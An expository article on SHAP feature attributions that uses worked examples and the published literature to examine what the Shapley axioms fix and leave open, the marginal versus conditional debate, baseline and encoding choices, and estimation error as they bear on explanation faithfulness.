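# What SHAP attributions can and cannot establish about explanation faithfulness

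## What a SHAP attribution is and what it means for an explanation to be faithful

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a family of methods for explaining individual outputs of a machine-learning model. Given a trained model and one input, such as a loan application or a photograph, SHAP returns a number for each feature of that input. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for that input and its output for a reference point. Lloyd Shapley devised the arithmetic in the early 1950s to divide a joint payoff among players in a cooperative game. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it shows how the model arrived at its output, and whether SHAP's numbers do this is a separate question.

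An attribution is a list of this kind, with one number per input feature for one output. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022), in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, begin with the linear model f(x) = β0 + β1·x1 + … + βd·xd. Feature i contributes βi·xi, which anyone can read off the model. A neural network or a large collection of decision trees carries out so many operations that no single parameter determines a feature's contribution.

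Even in a linear model, the product βi·xi measures a feature's contribution only relative to a value of zero, and zero may have no special meaning. Chen and colleagues give an example of two equivalent models, one that codes men as 0 and one that codes them as 1. Both return the same output for the same man, but the attribution to his gender is 0 in the first model and −10 in the second. An attribution therefore needs a baseline, which is a reference input (or a set of them) that supplies values for the features treated as unknown, and its value is always relative to that baseline.

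When the features are pixels or patches of an image, software usually draws the attribution as a heatmap over the picture, called a saliency map. Some authors reserve the word "saliency" for gradient-based methods. *Towards Faithful Model Explanation in NLP* (Lyu, Apidianaki and Callison-Burch, 2024), a survey of more than 110 explanation methods for language models, points out that the word describes only the form of the result. A SHAP attribution over image patches is therefore also a saliency map.

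### The Shapley value

A cooperative game consists of a set N of d players and a rule v that gives a payoff v(S) for every group S of players, called a coalition. Chen and colleagues use the example of a company whose profit on a given day depends on which employees come to work. The owner knows the profit for every possible group of employees and wants to divide the full-staff profit fairly. An employee's marginal contribution to a group is the difference in profit between a day when she joins that group and the same day without her. But her contribution depends on who else is present. For example, a second cashier adds little when the first is already there.

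Shapley's answer was to let the players arrive one at a time, record what each adds on arrival, and average over all possible orders of arrival. In symbols, the Shapley value of player i is

φi(v) = Σ [ |S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over every coalition S that does not contain i. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of i to S. The first bracket is the share of the d! possible orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i, since there are |S|! ways to arrange those who come earlier and (d − |S| − 1)! ways to arrange those who come later.

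Shapley derived the average from four axioms, or conditions on a fair division. In their lecture slides *Shapley values*, Covert and Lee (2022) state them as follows.

- Efficiency: the credits add up to the whole payoff. φ1 + … + φd = v(N) − v(∅), where ∅ is the empty coalition.
- Symmetry: players who always contribute the same receive the same. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every S containing neither i nor j, then φi = φj.
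- Null player: a player who never adds anything receives nothing. If v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every S, then φi = 0.
- Additivity: the credits for two games played together are the sums of the credits for each. φi(v + w) = φi(v) + φi(w). Covert and Lee use the slightly stronger form, linearity, which also lets one multiply a game by a constant.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four.

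To apply Shapley values to a model, one treats the features as players and the model's output as the payoff. A model normally needs a value for every feature, and game theory doesn't specify how to handle absent ones. The value function does this by defining the model's output when only the features in a set S are known. The simplest version sets every unknown feature to its baseline value. Two common alternatives, marginal SHAP and conditional SHAP, average the model's output over many possible values of the unknown features. Marginal SHAP draws those values without regard to the known features, while conditional SHAP draws them given the known features. For images, features are made absent by hiding parts of the picture. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, cuts a photograph into four patches and blacks out the absent ones, so the game consists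 of the model's outputs on 16 versions of the photograph, one for each combination of visible patches.

A small case shows the whole calculation. Suppose a lender scores applicants with

f = 10·x1 + 10·x1·x2,

where x1 is 1 for an applicant with a steady job and x2 is 1 for an applicant with savings. The job is worth 10 points. Savings are worth another 10, but only together with a job. An applicant has both, so the input is (1,1), and the baseline is (0,0), an applicant with neither. The four coalition values are v(∅) = f(0,0) = 0, v({1}) = f(1,0) = 10, v({2}) = f(0,1) = 0 and v({1,2}) = f(1,1) = 20. Two features can arrive in two orders:

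| Order of arrival | Job (x1) adds | Savings (x2) add |
|---|---|---|
| Job, then savings | 10 | 10 |
| Savings, then job | 20 | 0 |
| Average | 15 | 5 |

The formula gives the same result. With d = 2, both weights equal 1/2, so φ1 = ½·(10 − 0) + ½·(20 − 0) = 15 and φ2 = ½·(0 − 0) + ½·(20 − 10) = 5.

The values 15 and 5 also follow from the axioms alone, without averaging. The score splits into 10·x1 and 10·x1·x2. In the first part, savings are a null player, so the job gets all 10 points. In the second, neither feature adds anything without the other, so symmetry and efficiency give them 5 each. By additivity, the job gets 10 + 5 and savings get 0 + 5. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the general proof of uniqueness, which has the same structure. It splits an arbitrary game into pieces that are each nonzero only when every member of a certain group is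 present, divides each piece equally within its group, and adds up the shares. The equal split of joint effects is thus a fairness convention built into the axioms, and nothing in the lender's formula assigns half of the joint bonus to the job.

### What SHAP added, and how software computes it

Sarpong and Commey trace the use of Shapley's rule on predictions to Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who explained individual classifications by dividing the change from an expected output among the feature values. Lundberg and Lee's *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) later added a common framework, a uniqueness theorem for it, new ways of estimating the values, and the name SHAP.

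An additive explanation approximates the model by g(z) = φ0 + φ1·z1 + … + φd·zd, where zi is 1 if feature i is known and 0 if it is unknown, and φi is the feature's attribution. Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods all produce explanations of this form. They also named three properties that such an explanation should have. Local accuracy requires the sum to match the model's output for the given input. Missingness requires a feature absent from the input to receive an attribution of zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every coalition, its attribution does not fall. They proved that, for a fixed value function, only Shapley values have all three properties.

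Several standard importance measures for trees violate consistency. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, compared two small decision trees that score a patient's risk from fever and cough. The trees are the same except that cough raises the score by more in the second. Those measures nonetheless gave cough less weight in the second tree than in the first, while Shapley values gave it more.

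Lundberg and Lee left symmetry out of their theorem's list of properties because they held that it follows from consistency. A counterexample in Van Batenburg's bachelor's thesis shows that it does not, so the published theorem needs correcting. The counterexample is a rule that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with what it adds at that moment. The rule has all three listed properties, yet it treats interchangeable features differently. For the lender's model it would return 10 and 10 if the job always came first, or 20 and 0 if the savings did. Van Batenburg restores uniqueness by adding symmetry back and restricting both symmetry and consistency to features that are present in the input. The correction does not change SHAP values in ordinary use, but it means that the equal treatment of features is a separate assumption.

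Exact SHAP values take a lot of computation because the number of coalitions doubles with each added feature, passing a million at 20 features. Practical software therefore relies on estimators, three of which recur in the literature.

KernelSHAP estimates Shapley values for any model by fitting the additive explanation g to the model's outputs on a sample of coalitions, weighted so that the fit gives the exact Shapley values when the sample includes every coalition. For the lender's model, we can do this by hand. The fit must match the model's score with neither feature and with both, so φ0 = 0 and φ1 + φ2 = 20. The remaining coalitions, job alone and savings alone, carry equal weight, so the regression minimises (10 − φ1)² + (0 − φ2)², which gives φ1 = 15 and φ2 = 5. Even this best fit gives a score of 15 for the job alone, where the true score is 10, and 5 for savings alone, where the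 true score is 0.

TreeSHAP computes exact Shapley values for ensembles of decision trees by tracking what share of all coalitions reaches each leaf. This reduces the computing time from exponential to polynomial. Lundberg and colleagues report that one explanation takes 0.08 seconds for a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values for neural networks by passing credit backward from layer to layer. Its rules come from DeepLIFT, an earlier method that compares each neuron's activation with its activation on a reference input, or baseline. Lundberg and Lee call the step that joins the layers a linear approximation. The original version used the average input as its only baseline. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) rejects this for non-linear models and uses a distribution of baselines instead. This is valid because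 SHAP values can be written as an average of attributions that each use a single baseline, as *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) points out.

If TreeSHAP gives a misleading attribution in an experiment, the cause is the Shapley value or the value function, because TreeSHAP's calculation is exact. DeepSHAP uses an approximation, so a poor result may come from the approximation alone.

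### Other attribution methods

Many of the experiments on faithfulness use methods other than SHAP, and the lender's model helps to tell them apart.

A gradient attribution takes the slope of the output with respect to each feature at the input itself. At (1,1) the slopes are 20 for the job and 10 for the savings, which do not add up to the score. Slopes can also miss a feature that matters, because they are near zero where the output has levelled off, even if the feature did much to bring the output to that level. Integrated Gradients averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies each average by the change in the feature. For the lender's model this gives 15 and 5, the same as the Shapley values, but the two methods do not always match. For the product x1²·x2, with the same input and baseline, Integrated Gradients gives two thirds of the output to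 x1 and one third to x2, while the Shapley values are one half each.

LIME perturbs the input, records the model's outputs, and fits a simple model to them, usually a linear one, giving more weight to perturbed inputs that are close to the original. When the fitted model is linear, LIME belongs to the same additive class as KernelSHAP, but its designers chose the weights by rule of thumb, so its coefficients generally differ from Shapley values. Grad-CAM applies to convolutional image networks. It uses the activation maps of one late layer, each of which shows where in the image the network responds to a particular pattern. It weights each map by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps, and keeps the positive part as a coarse heatmap.

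### Faithfulness and plausibility

These methods often return different numbers, so researchers need a standard for judging which attribution is better. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) separate two standards that earlier work had often conflated. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation "reflects the true reasoning process of the model". Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people.

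Neither faithfulness nor plausibility guarantees the other. Lyu and colleagues give two extreme examples. A printout of all the model's weights would be perfectly faithful but would convince nobody. One could also ask people which features they would use for the task and present their answers as the explanation of the model, which would look right to everyone but have no connection with the model.

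Jacovi and Goldberg worry about explanations that are plausible but unfaithful. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and who believes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. In a second thought experiment, a system highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights signal that the output is correct, even though the highlighted words are chosen at random. Better decisions therefore don't prove that an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement of an explanation's quality, because people who could recognise the faithful explanation would already understand the model.

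The early evidence for SHAP only partly meets this standard. Lundberg and Lee asked online participants to divide credit in two toy problems, one about a sickness score and one about three men sharing a prize, and found that the answers agreed with SHAP much more closely than with LIME or DeepLIFT. In the 2018 study of trees, Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 people the first fever-and-cough tree and asked them to divide a 60-point rise in risk between the two symptoms. The most common answer was an equal split, which is also the SHAP answer. Jacovi and Goldberg cite the 2017 paper as an example of work that conflates plausibility with faithfulness. The criticism is justified, although the participants saw the complete rule they were explaining and so were not guessing at a hidden model. Their answers support the Shapley value's way of sharing joint credit, which many people find fair, but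 they don't show whether an attribution for a large network tracks anything inside it.

An attribution that looks wrong doesn't by itself show whether the model or the attribution is at fault. Lyu and colleagues note that if an attribution for a film-review classifier highlights "the" and "a" instead of "awesome", the model may really rely on those words because of some quirk in its training data, or the model may be sound and the attribution unfaithful.

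Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition. Researchers tend to define it through whatever test they run, and Jacovi and Goldberg identify three assumptions behind these tests: that equal predictions mean equal reasoning, that similar outputs for similar inputs mean similar reasoning, and that parts of the input contribute independently. They do not endorse the third, and the lender's model illustrates a reason to doubt it. Savings add 10 points for an applicant with a job and nothing for an applicant without one, so no single number for savings is right in both cases, and any summary this short must leave something out. Because a determined critic can always find a counterexample, Jacovi and Goldberg advise asking how faithful a method is, and for which models, tasks and inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

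### Four claims a reader might draw

Judging faithfulness by degree still requires a specific claim to judge. Someone who sees "job 15, savings 5" might take it to mean any of the following, each a stronger claim than the one before.

1. The sum claim: the numbers add up to the model's output minus its output at the baseline.
2. The dependence claim: the output depends on the features with non-zero numbers and on no others.
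3. The change claim: the numbers predict how the output will move if a feature changes.
4. The mechanism claim: the numbers describe the computation inside the model.

The sum claim holds for exact Shapley values by the efficiency axiom, and KernelSHAP imposes it as a constraint. But it is a weak claim, because the pairs 20 and 0, 10 and 10, and 0 and 20 would also satisfy it.

The Shapley axioms guarantee that a feature that never changes the value function receives an attribution of zero. A feature that does change it can also receive zero, because positive and negative contributions can cancel in the average. A nonzero attribution doesn't always show that the model uses the feature either, because conditional SHAP can assign one to an unused feature that is correlated with a feature the model does use.

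The change claim fails even for the lender's model, which has only two features and exact Shapley values. Removing the job from the applicant who has both lowers the score by 20, but the job's attribution is 15. Removing the savings instead lowers it by 10, but their attribution is 5. For the applicant with neither, adding a job raises the score by 10 and adding savings doesn't change it. The 15 is the average of 10 and 20, and the 5 is the average of 0 and 10, and adding or removing one feature never changes the score by either amount. Chen and colleagues also stress that marginal SHAP concerns interventions on the model's inputs, rather than changes in the applicant's life. An applicant who takes a job may well acquire savings as a result. Sarpong and Commey regard confusing attributions with causal effects as a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

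The mechanism claim is the strongest. A programmer could write the lender's score as 10·x1 + 10·x1·x2, which computes two terms and adds them, or as 10·x1·(1 + x2), which adds first and then multiplies. Both programs return the same score for every applicant, so their coalition values and Shapley values are identical even though their steps differ. Lyu and colleagues make the same point with sorting algorithms, which return the same sorted list through different steps. Jacovi and Goldberg's definition of faithfulness, which refers to the model's true reasoning process, is closest to this claim, and the judge in their example has accepted it.

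## Proofs about what the Shapley axioms fix and what they leave open

The two programs for the lender's score receive identical Shapley values, but a single model can also receive different Shapley values depending on the value function. The uniqueness theorem allows this because it applies only once the value function is fixed. The version van Batenburg proves takes as given a model, an input and a function that converts each pattern of known and unknown features into an input the model can process. A different function produces a different game, and the axioms then determine a different attribution.

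The Shapley axioms do not fix the baseline, and different baselines can give different attributions. Take f = x1 + x2 and the input (1,1). With the baseline (0,0), each feature adds 1 regardless of the order in which the features are added, so the attribution is (1, 1). With the baseline (1,0), x1 equals 1 whether or not it is in the coalition. The coalition values are then v(∅) = 1, v({1}) = 1, v({2}) = 2 and v({1,2}) = 2, and the attribution is (0, 1). Both attributions satisfy all four axioms. The first explains why the output is 2 instead of 0, and the second explains why it is 2 instead of 1.

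Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, regard this as useful flexibility. For an applicant refused a loan, they suggest a baseline with the same age as hers, so that all the credit goes to features she can change. They admit that the user then has to choose the baseline and keep it in mind when interpreting the attributions. Age gets zero here because the baseline matches the applicant's age, so the zero doesn't show that the model ignores age.

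The user also has to decide which output to explain. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, compared attributions for a model's probability, its log-odds and its accept-or-reject decision, and found that they can differ in the sign they give a feature and in which feature they rank as most important. Suppose a model computes log-odds of −3 + 4·x1 + 2·x2 and accepts an applicant when the result is above zero. At (1,1), with the baseline (0,0), the attribution for the log-odds is (4, 2). For the decision it is (1, 0), because x1 alone determines the decision.

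### A copied feature

Marginal and conditional SHAP both average over many possible values of the unknown features, but they can disagree about whether a feature matters at all. Suppose the model is f = x1, which ignores x2. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both are +1 or −1 with equal probability. At the input (1,1), the output is 1 and the average output is 0, so the two features' attributions must sum to 1.

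| Known features | Marginal average | Conditional average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 1 | 1 |
| x2 | 0 | 1 |
| x1 and x2 | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |

The averages differ only when x2 alone is known. Marginal SHAP then draws x1 independently of x2, so x1 is +1 and −1 equally often and the average output is 0. Conditional SHAP draws x1 given that x2 is 1, so x1 must also be 1 because the two are copies.

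The half credit for x2 is consistent with the null-player axiom because that axiom concerns the value function, and in the conditional game x2 adds 1 when it arrives before x1. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, make this point with the same example but code the features as 0 and 1, which halves the attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi therefore state a separate axiom about the model itself, Dummy, which requires a feature's attribution to be zero if changing that feature never changes f. Marginal SHAP satisfies Dummy and conditional SHAP does not. Sundararajan and Najmi also fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients. The model used only three of the ten available measurements, yet conditional SHAP gave nonzero attributions to the other seven.

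Imperfect correlation has a milder effect of the same kind. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) considers f = x1 + 2·x2 + 3·x3 at the input (1,1,1), where the features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Marginal SHAP gives (1, 2, 3) regardless of any correlation. In conditional SHAP, if x2 and x3 have correlation ρ, learning that x2 is 1 raises the expected value of x3 from 0 to ρ. So x2 contributes 2 + 3ρ if it is added before x3 and 2 − 2ρ if it is added after. The average is 2 + ρ/2, and the same calculation gives 3 − ρ/2 for x3. As ρ approaches 1, both attributions approach 2.5, although the coefficients are 2 and 3. When all features are independent, marginal and conditional SHAP agree, as Sundararajan and Najmi prove.

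*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) adds another value function, which sets the known features to their values and lets the other features change according to the causal relations among them. For the copied feature, the attribution depends on the causal relation between x1 and x2. If x2 causes x1, setting x2 to 1 also sets x1 to 1, and the attribution is (1/2, 1/2). If x1 causes x2, or something else causes both, setting x2 has no effect on x1, and the attribution is (1, 0). The recorded data would look the same in all three cases. The term "interventional" can be confusing because *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses it for a causal value function, while most authors use it for marginal SHAP.

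### The dispute over marginal and conditional SHAP

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages but computed marginal ones, which they justified by assuming that the features are independent. Janzing and colleagues argue that SHAP should be defined with marginal averages, and that efforts to estimate the conditional averages more accurately made SHAP worse.

Their argument rests on the difference between changing a person's life and changing a number entered into the model. A person's income may be tied to her education and age, but we can change any of the model's inputs while leaving the others alone. To find the effect of one input, we set it to a value and average the model's output as the other inputs vary as they usually do. We can compute this marginal average without knowing what causes income or education, because the only causal fact involved is that the model's inputs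 determine its output.

Sundararajan and Najmi also reject conditional SHAP, but one of their objections is weaker than it looks. They claim that it violates linearity, the stronger form of additivity. In their example, the input is x = 5, y = 5, a rare combination in data where x is otherwise 1 and y is 1 or 2. The feature y receives 22.5 for the function y² and nothing for the function x, where it does not appear, but it receives only 13.25 for the function y² + x. However, y is the only player when they explain y² and one of two players when they explain the sum. If both features are players throughout, y receives 11.25 for y² and 2 for x, which add up to 13.25. The example therefore shows that attributions depend on which features one counts as players, not that conditional SHAP violates linearity.

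Chen and colleagues (2020) argue that neither marginal nor conditional SHAP is right in general. They recommend marginal SHAP to people who want to be "true to the model", and conditional SHAP to people who want to be "true to the data", meaning that they use the model only to find relationships in the world.

They support this with two experiments. In one, they trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, to predict default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal or conditional SHAP, then replaced up to ten of them, one at a time, with their average values. The marginal ranking reduced the predicted log-odds of default much faster. This result was guaranteed because, in a linear model, marginal SHAP gives feature i the attribution βi·(xi − μi), where μi is the feature's average, and the log-odds fall by exactly this amount when μi replaces xi.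 No other ranking could have done better, so the experiment illustrates the definition of marginal SHAP but provides no independent evidence for it.

The other experiment used real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia. Chen and colleagues picked 40 of 1,000 genes at random and simulated a drug response as the sum of those 40 plus noise, so they knew which genes drove the response. They then fitted a Lasso model, a linear regression that tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP, because it also gave credit to dropped genes that were correlated with the ones the model kept. These attributions are useful for choosing which genes to test in a laboratory, but they would be misleading as an explanation of the Lasso model's predictions, since the model doesn't use the dropped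 genes.

The same trade-off appears when someone audits a model for discrimination. Chen and colleagues trained a model of five-year mortality on 25,535 people and left out body mass index. Conditional SHAP still gave body mass index credit because it is correlated with features the model uses. They see this as a way to detect a model that relies on stand-ins for a forbidden feature. Sundararajan and Najmi warn that an auditor could conclude that the model uses a feature its designers deliberately excluded. A nonzero attribution can arise in either case, so an auditor who has only that number can't tell whether the model uses the feature itself or only features correlated with it.

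The case for marginal SHAP is stronger when the question is how a model reached its output, because marginal SHAP never credits a feature that the model ignores. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) still described the debate as ongoing. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) reports that the marginal version has become dominant and that the most widely used software computes it.

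### Inputs that never occur

Marginal SHAP has its own drawback: it runs the model on off-distribution inputs whenever features depend on each other, because it keeps the known features' values from one example and fills in the unknown features with values from others. For example, finding the marginal average for the copied feature when only x2 is known requires running the model on the input (−1, 1) half of the time. The data never contain this input, because x1 and x2 are always equal.

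This is harmless when we know the formula is f = x1. But a trained model's training data contains no examples of what to return for (−1, 1). For example, four models could agree whenever x1 = x2, and therefore on every input that can occur.

| Model | Marginal SHAP at (1,1) | Conditional SHAP at (1,1) |
|---|---|---|
| x1 | (1, 0) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| x2 | (0, 1) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| (x1 + x2)/2 | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
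| 2·x1 − x2 | (2, −1) | (1/2, 1/2) |

Marginal SHAP can distinguish the four formulas only because it evaluates them on inputs that never occur. Conditional SHAP uses only inputs that can occur, so it can't distinguish a model that uses x1 from one that uses x2.

Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) call this choice a catch-22 in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. They illustrate the off-distribution problem with a dataset that includes an engineered feature x3 equal to x1·x2. Marginal SHAP will almost always combine x1 and x2 with a value of x3 that is not their product. The model's output on such inputs may have nothing to do with what it learned, yet it still affects the attribution. Researchers have also built models whose attributions misrepresent what the models use.

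Conditional SHAP avoids these inputs, but Kumar and colleagues point out that calculating it exactly requires a separate distribution for each of the 2^d possible sets of known features. Researchers have to estimate these distributions with additional models, so the attributions depend partly on how well those models fit the data.

Kumar and colleagues also raise an objection that applies even when features are independent and the two versions agree. Suppose a model multiplies its features together, and each has an average of zero. The average output is then zero until every feature is known, so all features get equal shares. With x1 = 10 and x2 = 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature receives 1/2. The equal split is defensible, since the product is zero if either factor is zero, but it doesn't show that x1 is a hundred times x2. Kumar and colleagues trace the problem to the additivity axiom,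 which suits models that are sums and is hard to motivate for others. They advise against using Shapley values to explain models except in narrow settings where the numbers have a clear interpretation.

### An irrelevant feature with the largest attribution

Marques-Silva and Huang (2023) make a different argument against SHAP in *Explainability is NOT a Game*. They compute exact Shapley values for small classifiers with independent features, so their findings cannot come from estimation error or from the choice between marginal and conditional averages.

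They define relevance logically. A set of features is sufficient for a prediction if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature from it would make it insufficient. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise.

Their example has four features, each 0 or 1 with equal chance. The classifier returns 1 if x1 is 0 and exactly one of x2, x3 and x4 is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0,0,0,0) the output is 0. Fixing x2, x3 and x4 at 0 guarantees this output whether x1 is 0 or 1, but leaving any of the three free does not. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {x2, x3, x4}, and x1 is irrelevant.

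The Shapley value of x1 depends on how the average output changes when x1 becomes known. Three of the 16 possible inputs return 1, so the average is 3/16 before any feature is known. All three have x1 = 0, so learning that x1 is 0 raises the average to 3/8. We repeat this calculation for the other coalitions, giving each of the four possible coalition sizes a total weight of 1/4.

| Features already known | Average before x1 | Average after x1 | Change |
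|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/16 | 3/8 | 3/16 |
| Any one of x2, x3, x4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Any two of x2, x3, x4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| x2, x3 and x4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The Shapley value of x1 is the average of the last column, which is 11/64, or about 0.172. Each of the other three features receives −23/192, or about −0.120. The irrelevant feature, x1, therefore has the largest attribution in absolute value.

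Marques-Silva and Huang then examined all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one for at least one input in 61.7 per cent of the functions, and outranks all the others for at least one input in 1.9 per cent. These percentages overstate how common the problem is, because they count a function even if only one of its 16 inputs is affected. Across about 1.05 million combinations of function and input, an irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in about 10 per cent and ranks first in about 0.16 per cent. The set of all possible four-feature functions also does not represent the models that people train. Marques-Silva and Huang nevertheless conclude that the use of Shapley values in explanation is "fundamentally flawed".

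Two years later, the same researchers and a co-author traced the fault to the value function. *Towards Trustable SHAP Scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2025) keeps the Shapley formula but replaces that function. In the main proposal, v(S) is 1 if the features in S are sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. They prove that a feature then receives a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant. In the four-feature example, v(S) is 1 only if S contains x2, x3 and x4, so these receive 1/3 each and x1 receives 0.

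Their paper also gives a two-feature case. A model returns −1/2 for (0,0), 3/2 for (0,1), and 1 for both (1,0) and (1,1). At (1,1), the usual SHAP values are 0 for x1 and 1/4 for x2. But x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1, so changing x2 has no effect at this input. The repaired value function gives 1 to x1 and 0 to x2.

The repair changes what the values measure. For any non-constant classifier they add up to 1, so they no longer add up to the difference between the output and the average output. They are also never negative, so they don't show the direction of a feature's effect. They can also be harder to compute. Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the repaired values is NP-hard for one class of Boolean circuits for which ordinary SHAP values can be computed in polynomial time. This means that no known algorithm computes the repaired values efficiently in every case.

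A version that needs less computation replaces the model's output with 1 when the prediction stays the same and 0 when it changes, then runs the ordinary SHAP software. On six small decision trees, this removed every case in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one. But it can't help with the four-feature classifier, whose output is already 0 or 1. There the replacement at most swaps the two values, which reverses the signs of the attributions but still leaves x1 ranked first.

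Létoffé and colleagues call SHAP scores misleading when they disagree with the logical definition of relevance, so the original attribution is a failure by definition, but only for someone who accepts that definition. A defender of SHAP can reply that x1 = 0 does matter to this classifier, because the output can be 1 only when x1 is 0. Learning that x1 is 0 doubles the chance of a 1, and the positive attribution correctly reflects this. The attribution measures how each feature shifts the average output, while logical relevance concerns what guarantees the output for one input.

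The reply defends the calculation, but not the common practice of treating the feature with the largest attribution as the main reason for the prediction. Someone who does this would name x1, yet changing x1 would not change the prediction. A well-chosen baseline can avoid this mistake. The input (0,0,0,0) differs from the baseline (0,0,0,1), where the classifier returns 1, only in x4, so x4 receives the whole difference of −1. The baseline (1,1,1,1) does not help, since x1 then receives 1/4 and each of the other features −1/12.

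### How the choice of features changes the attribution

The axioms take the list of players as given, but the same information can often be encoded as features in several ways. Suppose a bank's program flags a payment if it was made abroad on 31 December, and the baseline is a domestic payment on 15 June. If the date is one feature, the date and the location each receive 1/2 for a flagged payment. If the day and the month are separate features, the program still flags the same payments, but all three features receive 1/3 and the date's total share rises to 2/3.

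A redundant column can shift credit the other way. Kumar and colleagues derive general formulas for the effect of adding a feature C that is an exact copy of B. For example, let f be the product of A and B, which are independent and equal to +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let both be 1. Conditional SHAP gives them 1/2 each. When C is added, A completes the product in every order where it follows B or C. This happens in two thirds of the orders, so A receives 2/3, while B and C receive 1/6 each. The total credit for the information in B falls from 1/2 to 1/3, although the model's behaviour on real data is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the same model could produce different numbers for this reason.

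Sundararajan and Najmi prove that single-baseline Shapley values stay the same when a feature is converted to different units, such as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, provided one also converts the baseline and adjusts the model to match. The difficulty arises when the dataset contains both the Celsius and Fahrenheit columns. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, propose that explanations should not change when a dataset contains redundant versions of a feature, and report that popular methods often violate this requirement. However, their measure deletes the copy's attribution instead of adding it to the original's, so it penalises a method for dividing credit between two copies even when the shares add up to the right total.

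The problem is especially serious when the features are points in space. In *OperatorSHAP*, Stiller, Czaja and colleagues (2026) study models of physical systems that accept measurements on any grid. Each grid point is a player, so halving the spacing on a line doubles the number of players and shrinks each one's share. They note that attributions are not comparable between samples whose grid points lie in different places, even if the number of points is the same. They replace the individual shares with a density over space, whose total over any region is that region's credit. Saliency maps that divide an image into different patches have the same problem.

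Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can disagree because they divide each feature's change differently. Ordinary SHAP moves a feature from its baseline value to its actual value in one step. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if one divides each feature's change into many small steps and treats every step as a player, the Shapley values approach those of Integrated Gradients. For (x1 + x2)³ at the input (5,1), with the baseline (0,0), whole features receive 170 and 46, while tiny steps lead to 180 and 36. The four standard axioms allow both results, along with infinitely many others. To single out the Shapley version, Sundararajan and Najmi need two more conditions, which are invariance to units and the requirement that raising a feature's value must not lower its attribution if the function never falls as that feature rises. Integrated Gradients is the unique method under a different set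 of conditions, so uniqueness alone is no reason to prefer either.

### Estimation error

Everything so far assumes exact Shapley values. How much estimation error matters depends on what the software is estimating. If the model and value function are fixed, sampling more coalitions brings KernelSHAP closer to the exact answer. Some faster methods can't be refined this way. For example, FastSHAP, which Stiller and colleagues build on, trains a second network to produce all of an input's Shapley values in a single pass, so that network's errors carry over into the explanation.

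DeepSHAP's answer can also depend on how a programmer arranged the calculation. Sundararajan and Najmi use the product x1·x2·x3, where each feature is 1 and each baseline value is 0. The exact Shapley values are 1/3 each. If the network multiplies x1 by x2 first, DeepSHAP divides the credit equally between that product and x3, then splits the product's half between x1 and x2, which gives 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the network multiplies x2 by x3 first, x1 receives 1/2 instead. This sensitivity to internal steps is not clear progress towards the mechanism claim, because it breaks the symmetry axiom and gives different answers for the same function.

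Estimating conditional averages is harder still. The obvious method is to average the model's output over all training examples that match the input on the known features, but with continuous measurements, often no other example matches exactly. Any one feature's value then identifies the input, so the first feature added gets the whole difference between the model's output for that input and its average output. Each feature comes first equally often across the orderings, so all features get equal attributions. Sundararajan and Najmi report that a tiny amount of noise in the diabetes data is enough to cause this. One can count close examples as matches, but they found that attributions changed when they raised the cutoff for a match from 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations, and they saw no clear way to choose between the two.

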